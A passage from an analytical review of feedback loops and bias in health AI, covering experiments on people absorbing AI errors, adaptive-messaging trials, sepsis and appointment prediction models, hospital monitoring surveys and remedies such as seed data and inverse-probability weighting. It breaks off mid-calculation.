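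The third correction kept 25 percent real data but favored synthetic reports that resembled real ones and real reports that were unusual, since unusual reports are more likely to contain rare findings. This raised the vocabulary from 43 to 93 words but barely changed perplexity, from 8.19 to 8.09. Image quality improved by 40 percent, to roughly the level of an unfiltered mix with half real data. Filtering therefore reduced the need for real data but did not eliminate it.

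These mixing experiments may be too pessimistic because they kept the training set the same size, so every synthetic report replaced a real one. An archive can add AI text while keeping its old records. He and colleagues tested something similar by training diagnostic models on 1,000 real X-rays, with and without 4,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic images brought no consistent benefit, but they did not cause a general collapse either. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it cannot show what would happen over several.

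In another respect, the experiments may be too optimistic, because each round included fresh reports that radiologists had written between 2011 and 2016, before AI drafting was common. A developer who trains on recent notes to keep up with changes in care may have few reports written without AI, and cannot separate human text from AI text unless the hospital has labelled which is which.

The share of human-written records may also differ between patients. An archive could be half human-written overall, but only a tenth human-written for people with a rare disease whose specialist clinic drafts most of its notes with AI. Under Taori and Hashimoto's limit, bias could then grow five times as large for those patients as for the whole archive. He et al. sampled real reports from the entire collection, so they did not test this case.

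## Experiments and trials with people

Biased advice usually alters later data only if someone acts on it. If a doctor overrules a wrong diagnosis, the error stays out of the patient's record. Laboratory experiments have tested how often people catch such errors, and whether they repeat them after they stop using the software. Researchers have also tested adaptive systems with people whom developers of health software often neglect, including patients with low incomes and Spanish speakers.

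### Errors that outlast the software

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) invented a disease so that medical knowledge could not affect their results. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells, and a majority of one color meant the patient had the disease. Some participants also saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, above each image. The recommendation was correct for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the 10 in which 40 percent of the cells were dark.

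In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the recommendations misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten images, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. The standardised difference was 0.59, a medium-sized effect. Both groups classified nearly all the other images correctly, so the task was easy.

In two further experiments, the researchers switched the AI off partway through. Vicente and Matute (2026) later repeated this test in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* and warned some participants that AI can be biased and wrong. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of image that the AI got wrong.

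| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| | No AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, 243 people | AI, then no AI, without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| | AI, then no AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No AI in either phase, with a warning | 4% | 6% |

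In all three experiments, people who had used the AI without a warning kept making many of its errors when they later worked without it. People who first practised alone made just as many errors once the AI was turned on as those who had not. Noticing errors in the recommendations was not enough to stop people from repeating them, since about 81 percent of participants in the 197-person experiment said they had detected some.

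People who had used the AI also showed its bias on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which it had never given a recommendation. In the experiment with 199 people, they classified 2.9 of five such images in the direction of the bias, compared with 2.2 for those who had not used the AI. The AI's users seem to have learned a rule from it instead of memorising its answers.

The 2026 replication is good evidence that the effect is real in this task, although it comes from the same two researchers. Evidence on whether warnings help is mixed. In the experiment with 243 people, the warning made little difference while the AI was on. Afterwards, the error rate was 15 percent for warned participants and 24 percent for unwarned ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another experiment, with 198 people, the same warning cut the error rate from about 30 to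 17 percent while the AI was on and from about 28 to 14 percent afterwards.

Vicente and Matute call the influence long-term, but the 2026 task took only about 13 minutes. A doctor may also learn later that a diagnosis was wrong, which could correct the habit. Still, the same effect may also occur in real clinics. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

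One remedy for feedback loops is to retrain a model on patients whose clinicians saw no score. Lasting effects would weaken this remedy. If those clinicians had already learned the old model's errors while treating other patients, they would repeat them, and the errors would end up in the new training data.

### From people to a model and back to people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot tracked how a bias passed from one group of people to a model and then to another group. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65 percent of new sets as more sad.

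The network amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy, only 63 percent accurate. When labels are hard to predict from the images, a model can improve its accuracy by favoring the more common label. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation with two artificial sets of labels, each 53 percent "more sad". The network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points when the labels were otherwise correct, but it chose "more sad" every time when they were random. The same problem could affect medical data if doctors often disagree about a diagnosis.

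Another 50 people then judged new sets of faces. In each trial with the AI, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Before they began working with the AI, they answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. Their first answers were "more sad" 50.7 percent of the time in the first block of trials with the AI and 61.4 percent in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's response to the same faces, so they were not simply copying it.

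People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no significant increase in bias, but those answers were also less biased than the network's, at 55 percent "more sad". To separate the effect of the answers' bias from the effect of their supposed source, Glickman and Sharot told some participants that the network's answers came from a person, and told others that people's answers came from an AI. In the last block, the first group chose "more sad" 55.3 percent of the time and the second group 54.6 percent. Both the network's stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI therefore contributed to the increase in participants' bias.

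This comes closer to a full feedback loop than the tissue experiments, in which the researchers chose the AI's errors in advance. But Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the last group's answers, so their results cannot show whether the bias would keep growing or level off.

Accurate advice also changed people's judgement. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points on average raised people's own estimates by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two effects were the same size on the researchers' standardised measure, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

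Glickman and Sharot also tested a social bias. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85 percent of the results showed White men. In an experiment with 100 people, those who saw some of these pictures became more likely to pick a White man as the probable financial manager, while those who saw abstract patterns did not.

### Clinicians given biased predictions

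Students and online volunteers may be easier to mislead than trained clinicians. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two descriptions had no AI prediction, three had predictions from a standard model and three had deliberately biased predictions.

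Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. According to Healthcare Dive, the standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if they also saw an explanation of its prediction. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to 61.7 percent.

Explanations did little to prevent this harm. One biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its explanation highlighted body fat on the image, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Clinicians who saw explanations still scored 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement over having no explanation. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* notes that the researchers designed the bias to be obvious, so clinicians may find subtler errors harder to spot.

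The 11-point drop applies to cases with biased predictions, so it does not measure the effect of a biased model across a whole hospital. A real model may give good advice about most other patients. Clinicians in a hospital can also examine the patient, order more tests and see whether treatment works.

Jabbour and colleagues tested only the step from a biased prediction to a wrong diagnosis. They did not check whether clinicians repeated the errors later, and they did not train a new model on the diagnoses. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, describes how the rest of the cycle might work. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, clinicians who rely on a model trained on those doctors' records could amplify the bias.

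### Learned messages for people with diabetes and depression

Unlike the experiments above, the DIAMANTE trial used a system that adapted to its users. Its algorithm learned which text messages led people to walk more. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Sixty-three came from public clinics in San Francisco, whose patients mostly have Medicaid, and 105 joined through online advertisements. Forty preferred Spanish to English.

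The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups for 168 days. The control group got only a weekly question about mood. For the random group, the software also sent randomly picked daily messages about their step counts and the benefits of walking. In the adaptive group, the algorithm chose the type of message and the time of day, using information such as age, depression symptoms and previous steps. It started with random choices and learned from participants' responses during the trial.

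The table gives daily steps estimated by a model that fitted a straight line to each group's data. The final column is each group's starting level plus its estimated rise.

| Group | Steps at the start | Rise over 168 days | Steps at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive messages | 3,197 | 606 (19%) | 3,803 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) | 3,757 |
| Control | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) | 3,616 |

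Steps rose significantly faster in the adaptive group than in the other two groups. However, the adaptive group also started lowest, and it ended only 46 steps a day ahead of the random group. The starting differences were not statistically significant and could be due to chance. If so, some of the rise may be a return to normal after an unusually inactive start.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the adaptive group's advantage over random messages was 1.6 to 4.9 extra steps for each day of the trial. This interval is probably too narrow, because the statistical model allowed people to start at different levels but assumed that everyone in a group improved at the same rate.

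The algorithm may have helped by sending more messages rather than by matching them to each person. Both sets of options included sending nothing, and the algorithm chose this less often than random selection did, so the adaptive group got about 1.85 messages a day, compared with about 1.56 for the random group.

Clinic patients seemed to benefit most. In the adaptive group, their steps rose by 31 percent, compared with 12 percent for people who had joined online. The adaptive group improved significantly faster than the other two groups only among clinic patients. One would expect the opposite if adaptive advice failed under-served patients. But 63 people across three groups is a small sample, and Aguilera and colleagues do not report a test of whether the benefit differed between clinic and online participants. They also give no separate results for Spanish speakers.

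The trial offers little evidence about sampling loops, in which badly served users leave. The researchers planned for 276 participants and recruited 195. They left 27 out of the analysis, including 13 who never installed the app or deleted it immediately. If the app was harder to use for some groups, data on those 13 people might have shown it.

### A benefit estimated from past records

A study of Medicaid patients reports a larger health benefit, but none of the patients received the algorithm's advice. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington whom care teams had offered help with problems such as chronic illness, housing, food and substance use. The algorithm learned from these records which of nine actions to recommend next in order to prevent emergency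 visits and hospital stays.

The researchers then used another model to estimate outcomes for patients whose records they had kept out of training. They estimated that 46 percent would have had an emergency visit or hospital stay under the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 58 percent under the care teams' choices. The estimated rate was therefore 12 percentage points lower with the algorithm (95 percent confidence interval, 2.2 to 21.8).

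The estimate depends heavily on advice that the care teams almost never gave. The algorithm recommended substance use support 26 percent of the time, while the teams chose it less than 0.1 percent of the time. The records therefore contain very few examples of what happens after that choice, so the model had to extrapolate.

Basu and colleagues got a similar result, 11.2 points, using doubly robust estimation. They take this as evidence that unmeasured differences between patients probably did not distort the estimate much. But the method protects against a mistake in one of its two statistical models, and it cannot correct for information missing from the records. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that a randomised trial would give stronger evidence. All six researchers worked at Waymark, a company in San Francisco.

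The study also reports that the algorithm was fairer than the care teams, as measured by the largest difference between groups in true positive or false positive rates. The gap by race and ethnicity was 8.9 percent for the care teams and 5.6 percent for the algorithm, which is still above the 5 percent that the researchers considered acceptable. The gap by gender was 5.3 percent for the care teams and 3.8 percent for the algorithm. The test set had only 318 patients, of whom about three would have been Asian and 16 Hispanic if it matched the full sample, so the comparison by race and ethnicity is unreliable for the smaller groups.

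The choice of target could also hide harm. Fewer hospital visits may mean that patients are healthier, or that they cannot get care when they need it. The algorithm recommended housing help in 3 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for the care teams, and food help in 1 percent, compared with 9 percent. If less help with housing or food made patients' lives harder without leading to hospital visits, the study's main measure would not show that harm.

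### Comparing groups with two or three ratings per story

NarraGive recommends stories by people who have lived through mental illness. *The Implementation of Recommender Systems for Mental Health Recovery Narratives* (Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues, 2024) evaluated it with data from two trials in England. In one trial, only 284 of the 739 participants, all with recent experience of psychosis, rated any stories. In the other, only 409 of the 1,023 participants, who had other mental health problems, did so. Half of the rated stories had no more than three ratings in the psychosis trial and no more than two in the other.

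The researchers compared two ways of predicting ratings. Content-based filtering looks for stories similar to those a person has rated highly, while collaborative filtering looks for patterns in many users' ratings. Slade and colleagues hid a quarter of the ratings, predicted them, and checked whether the system overestimated more for some groups than for others. They focused on overestimates because these could lead the system to recommend a story that leaves someone less hopeful. Their measure, which comes from work by Yao and Huang, is

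(1/n) Σ |max(0, p₁ − r₁) − max(0, p₂ − r₂)|

where n is the number of stories, p₁ and p₂ are the average predicted ratings in the two groups, and r₁ and r₂ are the average actual ratings. A value of 0 means that the system overestimated equally for both groups.

For hopefulness ratings in the psychosis trial, content-based filtering had gaps of 0.40 by ethnicity and 0.43 by gender, while collaborative filtering had gaps of about 0.34 and 0.37. Collaborative filtering also had smaller gaps in the other trial. Learning from other users may therefore have made the system fairer.

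There are too few ratings to support that conclusion. A quarter of the psychosis trial's 2,288 ratings is 572, or about 1.5 hidden ratings for each of the 375 stories, before they are divided into groups. If the system predicts a rating of 2 for everyone, and a story has one hidden rating from each group, a 1 and a 3, the measure is 1 for that story, although the difference may be purely personal taste.

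The measure also ignores the direction of the difference, so a gap of 0.34 does not show which group the system served worse. Collaborative filtering predicted ratings more accurately overall, which could explain its smaller gaps. Slade and colleagues had so few participants from most ethnic minorities that they compared White British people with everyone else. Combining those groups could hide opposite errors for, say, Black Caribbean and Chinese users.

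NarraGive's design limited one kind of feedback loop. People could browse the collection or ask for a random story, and 56 percent of requests in the psychosis trial and 63 percent in the other trial did not use personalised recommendation. These requests could produce ratings of stories the algorithms would not have chosen. But Slade and colleagues tracked accuracy over time only for all users together, so they could not tell whether predictions became worse for a minority of users.

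### When people's judgements become the labels

The laboratory experiments are strong evidence that biased advice can change people's judgement, but not an argument against adaptive advice in general, because people's judgement improved when Glickman and Sharot gave them accurate advice. DIAMANTE gives modest evidence that an algorithm can help under-served patients when it learns from their own responses. The Medicaid study adds little to this evidence because it estimated its benefit without changing anyone's care, and NarraGive adds little because it had too few ratings to compare groups reliably.

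When people absorb a system's bias, the danger is greatest if their judgements become training labels, as clinicians' diagnoses often do. In DIAMANTE, phones counted steps, so a participant's mistaken belief could affect the data only by changing how much they walked or carried the phone. An app that learns from ratings is more vulnerable to this problem, because users may give high ratings to advice that repeats an error they now believe.

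None of these trials measured the harm of leaving a group out of the training data. Researchers could measure it by training one version of DIAMANTE's algorithm on people recruited online and another on clinic patients, then randomly assigning new clinic patients to one of the two. If both versions worked equally well, the missing data would matter little for these messages. If the version trained on online recruits did worse, researchers could keep retraining both versions to see whether the gap closed or grew.

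## Observations of systems in use, and surveys of those who run them

To show that a health recommender system is making its own bias worse, researchers would have to observe that the model affects care, the care affects the records, the records affect the next model, and the error grows for one group. They have observed the first three steps in field studies and trials, occasionally in the same system, but apparently never all four.

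### Sepsis scores that rise after doctors act

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested whether version 1 of the Epic sepsis model detected sepsis before clinicians did, using data from 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 to 2020. Hospitals don't record when a doctor first suspects sepsis, so the researchers used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of suspicion.

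The timing matters because the model's inputs include antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00, the score jumps at 2:20, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 3:00. A standard evaluation credits the model with a 40-minute warning, although the doctor already suspected it. In 84.8 percent of the Michigan sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition.

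| Predictions included | AUC | Flagged stays that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the definition and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of all stays, so flags raised before clinicians acted were about as useful as picking patients at random.

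The model's reliance on treatment data explains only part of this fall. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used no information about clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Early prediction is harder for any model because the records contain less. The scoring method, which used the highest score from each stay, may also have lowered the Epic model's AUC. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for days, which gave them more chances for a high score, while half of those with sepsis met the definition within five hours. This difference could help explain an AUC below 0.5.

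The study observed one step of the loop, care affecting records, in a deployed algorithm. It did not retrain the model, compare groups of patients, or show that alerts changed care. Kamran and colleagues cite work by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when a hospital used the model. A feedback loop that runs through treatment cannot start if the alerts don't change treatment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that version 1 alerts had a median lead time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

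Version 2 performs much better on this test. When Wong and colleagues measured it against the same kind of orders, its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the four health systems, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted. The Michigan results for version 1 therefore should not be applied to the current model.

However, version 2 trains on each hospital's own data, so a hospital's records can influence its next model. Its label is Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model trained on that label may therefore learn from hours when treatment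 had already begun. None of these studies measured how much this changes the model or whether it affects some patients more than others.

### Reminder calls that prevent the predicted outcome

Models that predict missed appointments provide clearer evidence that a prediction can change an outcome, because several health systems have tested them in randomised trials. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) describes a trial by Tarabichi and colleagues at a US health system that serves many low-income patients. Schedulers called a randomly chosen half of the patients whom the model gave at least a 15 percent risk of missing an appointment. The calls reduced missed appointments from 36 to 33 percent overall, and from 42 to 36 percent among Black patients.

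This is a self-defeating prediction in a working clinic. The model affected care, and the care changed the attendance records. As in the hospital prevention program example, retraining on those records without accounting for the calls could take calls away from the patients they help most. Black patients benefited more from the calls, so this could also harm them more. But the trial included no retraining, and its measured effect was a narrower racial gap.

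Clinics also use these predictions to double-book appointments. A patient predicted to miss a visit may arrive, face a long wait and skip the next visit, which would make the prediction self-fulfilling. Flagel notes that overbooking may harm patients who do turn up, but the cited evidence on its effects is very uncertain. One health system refused on fairness grounds to use its vendor's model for overbooking. The model's inputs included ethnicity, religion and financial class.

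### Why old hospital records lose value

A hospital order recommender suggests tests and treatments, much as an online shop suggests products that people often buy together. Researchers built one from the records of an academic hospital and checked how well it predicted doctors' orders for patients admitted in 2013.

| Source of the suggestions | AUC | Suggestions that doctors ordered | Doctors' orders that it suggested |
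|---|---|---|---|
| One month of records from 2012 | 0.91 | 27% | 52% |
| Twelve months of records from 2009 | 0.88 | 22% | 43% |
| The hospital's existing order sets, written by people | 0.81 | 16% | 35% |

Using all the records from 2009 to 2012 was no better than using 2012 alone, unless older records counted for less. The best results came from halving a record's weight about every four months. On that schedule, a year-old record counts for an eighth as much as a new one, and all the records together carry less weight than six months of new data would at full weight.

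This could worsen representation bias. If a hospital sees 24 patients a year with a rare condition, four years of equally weighted records contain 96 of them. Under the four-month schedule, those 96 records have the combined weight of about 12.

The result also complicates the advice to keep old records when retraining. Keeping them slowed the damage in simulations, but they may describe care that doctors no longer give. To keep its recommendations current, a hospital has to rely on recent records, which its own software is most likely to have affected.

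The experiment observed only how records affect the next model. It used past data, so the suggestions could not have influenced the 2013 orders, and the changes in practice had other causes. If doctors did follow such suggestions, their orders would enter the next training set and make the recommender look more accurate. Agreement with doctors' orders does not show that those orders were best for the patients, and the published comparison did not separate results by patient group.

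### Prognosis in intensive care

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a review, describes feedback loops in both directions, but its main examples are hypothetical. In one, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 percent predicted chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9 percent chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. For the next five years, such patients don't get ECMO and more of them die. The retrained model then predicts a zero percent chance. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital cannot find out because it no longer uses it on these patients.

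This example contains all four steps, including an error that grows for one group, but the patients and percentages are invented. It also depends on the hospital always applying the cutoff. If doctors sometimes overruled the model, a few survivors would appear in the records and the prediction would not fall to zero.

In one example, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and a steroid, the blood pressure holds, and the prediction counts as an error. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If they nearly always follow it and the model's accuracy falls, their treatment may be preventing the outcomes it predicts. High adherence alone would not prove this, since clinicians can also follow bad advice.

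Doctors' own forecasts provide real cases of self-fulfilling prediction. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* reviews research on people with severe brain injuries. A poor prognosis is a central reason for withdrawing life support, and withdrawal often happens within days of admission, when doctors acknowledge that recovery is hard to predict. Several of the reviewed papers describe the risk of self-fulfilling prophecies. The review also mentions patients who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal to allow for organ donation.

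In a study by Sadaka and colleagues that the review cites, 14.5 percent of patients who initially had the lowest possible coma score had a good outcome six months after their injury, so a very poor early sign does not rule out recovery. The figure does not show how many patients who died after life support was withdrawn would have recovered, because they may have had worse injuries than those who stayed on it.

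In these cases, which involved no algorithm, doctors' prognoses affected care, and the care affected the recorded outcome. A model trained on the records would learn from deaths that followed withdrawal of care, so it could reproduce the doctors' pessimism from its first prediction.

### Looking for a complete loop

A small trial, REINFORCE, comes closest to a complete loop in Flagel's survey. Lauffenburger and colleagues gave 60 people with diabetes electronic pill bottles that tracked whether they took their medicine. An algorithm chose daily text messages and learned from the pill-bottle data. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher than in a group that got no messages (95 percent confidence interval, 1.7 to 27.1).

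The model affected behavior, the behavior was recorded, and the records changed the model's next choices. DIAMANTE and PEARL are designed to follow the same three steps. The main unknown for adaptive health apps is therefore whether errors grow for some groups, and a trial with 60 people is too small to answer that.

| Case | Who or what made the prediction | Steps observed |
|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Deployed algorithm | Care affected records |
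| Calls to prevent missed appointments | Deployed algorithm | Model affected care; care affected records |
| Order recommender | Algorithm tested on past data | Records affected the next model |
| ECMO and low blood pressure | Hypothetical algorithms | None |
| Withdrawal of life support | Doctors | Prognosis affected care; care affected records |
| REINFORCE | Adaptive algorithm in a trial | Model affected care; care affected records; records affected the next model |

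A search of PubMed and preprints found no deployed health system in which researchers had observed all four steps. The search was not exhaustive. It did not examine three risk scores that are good places to look for a loop because they have been in use for years: MELD, which helps decide who gets a donor liver; REACH VET, which identifies US veterans at risk of suicide; and SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland.

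Flagel found a similar gap in research on missed appointments and adherence. Only three of the studies examined used an intervention's results to change what the system did. One was REINFORCE. Another tested nine versions of a text reminder at 14 Israeli hospitals, adopted the best one and then stopped learning. The third, a maternal health program in India, decided each week which women should get a call from a health worker, but it had learned the effects of calls from historical records. Flagel's list isn't exhaustive either.

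These gaps do not show that harmful loops are rare. The cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited gave biased scores for years before outsiders obtained the data to detect the bias.

### Why harm is hard to see in the records

A hospital can run a new model on old records to see when it would have raised an alert. But *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that those alerts never happened. If a patient's old record would have triggered six alerts overnight, the first alert in real use might have led to treatment that prevented the other five. Old records therefore cannot show how many alerts the model would raise in use, or how many patients it would help.

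After release, the problem is reversed. The hospital sees what happened with the alert but not what would have happened without it.

Following a system's advice sometimes prevents the outcome from being recorded. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates software that advises doctors to skip a laboratory test when it predicts the result with high confidence. If doctors always comply, the only results recorded are those the model predicted with less confidence. Its measured accuracy can then fall even though the model has not changed.

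One correction gives extra weight to the tests that doctors order against the advice. Each of these results gets a weight of

1 / (1 − a)

where a is the share of suggestions that doctors accept. If they accept 80 percent, each remaining result counts five times. This works if doctors' decisions to ignore the advice are unrelated to the result. If they mostly ignore it for patients who look unusually ill, the remaining results come from the wrong patients, and weighting them more heavily makes matters worse. When doctors accept every suggestion, there is nothing left to weight.

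The hospital also has to know the value of a. A log may record that an alert appeared but not whether the doctor read it, agreed with it or had already decided to act. Similarly, a health app can record that it suggested a walk and that the person walked an hour later, but the person may have been going to the shops anyway. Randomising the suggestions makes it possible to estimate their average effect without knowing the reason for each walk.

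### How often hospitals check and update their models

US hospitals report a fair amount of testing of their predictive AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey in which 71 percent of hospitals said they used predictive AI in their records system in 2024. The table covers the hospitals that used it.

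| Check | At least a few models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after release | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias has risen since 2023, when it was 44 percent. Reports that fewer than half of hospitals test for bias, such as Healthcare Dive's, use the 2023 data.

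These figures probably give too favorable a picture. About half of the hospitals responded, usually through their chief information officer, and the published percentages count a brief check the same as a thorough comparison of patient groups. A single test for bias also cannot detect a feedback loop. Chang and colleagues report that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test models locally. These hospitals were also less likely to use predictive AI at all, so fewer of their patients were exposed to it.

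Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that developers had updated seven of them (13 percent). At least four of the seven updates were recalibrations, which adjust the predicted risks to match recent outcomes, and two removed inputs. Only 27 percent of the 56 models had been tested on data from outside the setting where they were developed.

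Infrequent updating limits one kind of feedback loop, since a model that never changes cannot learn from its own effects. But a fixed model can still influence records that are later used to train a different model. Infrequent updating also leaves researchers with few successive versions to compare. The review included only published models and its search ended in January 2024, so it provides little evidence about commercial products that now retrain on local data.

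In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. They argue that existing monitoring is often manual and sporadic, and that average results can hide worsening results for one group of patients. Checking each group requires confirmed outcomes, which are often late, expensive or missing, especially for small groups.

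### What developers and clinicians say

For *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (2023), Nichol, Sankar and colleagues interviewed 40 people at 15 US organizations building predictive tools for health care. The developers identified risks including bias, loss of privacy and disruption of the health system, but they differed widely on how responsible they were for preventing them. The researchers concluded that there were no robust procedures for assessing these harms. The interviews took place in 2019 and 2020, so practice may have improved since.

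More recent interviews still show disagreement about who should act. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, developers felt responsible for building accurate systems and reducing bias, but most developers and clinicians thought no single person or organization could be held responsible for safety. Patients expected their clinician or health system to decide whether an algorithm was safe. Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* generally wanted vendors and health care providers to share the monitoring, and one objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework".

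Shared responsibility for monitoring AI tools can mean that nobody monitors them. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* argues that health systems have more incentive to adopt new tools than to look for harm from existing ones. A legal scholar interviewed for the study said it would be hard to prove that a model had harmed a patient who was already sick. The scholar also expected an error caused by too little training data from the patient's ethnic group to be "hard to catch".

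The evidence may also be split between organizations. A hospital has records of what happened to its patients, but the vendor may be the only one with records of the data used to train each version. Tracing an error from one version to the next requires both.

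## Remedies and legal duties

Researchers have apparently never observed a complete harmful loop in a deployed health recommender system, so they haven't been able to show that any remedy stops one there. The support for each remedy comes from theory, simulations and trials with other aims. Developers can still act without waiting for better evidence, because some remedies require few resources and are useful even if no loop exists.

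### Seeding a system with a missing group's preferences

A new recommender has no data on its users' preferences, which is called the cold start problem. Developers often use existing data instead, which may come mostly from a majority group. If other people then get irrelevant advice and leave, a sampling loop begins. Seeding means collecting preferences in advance from the people the system is meant to serve, so that the first advice suits them better.

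Sehgal, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe crowdsourcing data for a health app in *The Benefits of Crowdsourcing to Seed and Align an Algorithm*. The app they were building uses MyHealthfinder, a US government website, to recommend articles on preventing disease to African American and Hispanic adults. They collected usable answers from 500 Black and 485 Hispanic adults in 64 days through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each usable response cost $6.74, compared with $40 to $102 for a similarly detailed public health survey.

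Respondents chose three health goals, read three articles about each, and rated how important the information was and how feasible it would be to use. They also rated six articles picked at random, so the data included opinions from people who would not have looked for those topics. The random articles alone should have produced 5,910 ratings, or about 64 for each of the 92 articles.

Both groups rated an article on stroke risk most important, but only two of their top five articles were the same. The researchers did not survey non-Hispanic White adults, so the ratings cannot show how badly a recommender trained on the majority would have served these groups. The study shows that seed data can be quick and cheap to collect. It does not show that they improve the advice, because the researchers had not yet compared the seeded recommender with an unseeded one.

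The respondents also differed from the app's intended users. Their average age was 32, and fewer than 1 percent were over 60, although stroke prevention matters most to older people. The app was partly for Spanish speakers, but the eligibility rules did not require anyone to speak Spanish. Sehgal and colleagues expect the app to correct such mismatches as it learns from its users. That correction requires ratings from badly served users, who in a sampling loop leave before rating enough articles.

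Seed data also lose influence over time. Suppose an app starts with 2,000 ratings, half of them from older adults, and then collects 2,000 a month, 5 percent of them from older adults. After a year, older adults account for only 8.5 percent of all ratings. The developer could keep recruiting older adults or give the seed ratings a fixed share of the total weight.

Ratings are also a weak measure of health benefit, and collecting more of them does not correct label bias. An exercise app needs data on what people do. Collecting it may mean giving people devices, as All of Us did with Fitbits, which costs far more than a short survey.

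### Random choices and known probabilities

Unlike seeding, exploration can show how people respond to advice that the system would otherwise never give them. It therefore addresses the ML model loop, as the simulation by Pagan and colleagues showed.

The chance of getting a piece of advice usually differs between people, which skews the results. Developers can correct this by weighting each record by one divided by that chance. If a user had a 10 percent chance of getting the advice, their record counts ten times. The example below uses invented numbers for an exercise app that sends strength prompts mostly to younger users.

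| | Older users | Younger users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of getting a strength prompt | 10% | 90% |
| Users who got one | 100 | 900 |
| Average extra activity per week | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Weight of each record | 10 | 1.11 |

If everyone got the prompt, the average gain would be 30 minutes. The plain average of the 1,000 records is 22 minutes, because most of them come from younger users. The weighted estimate is

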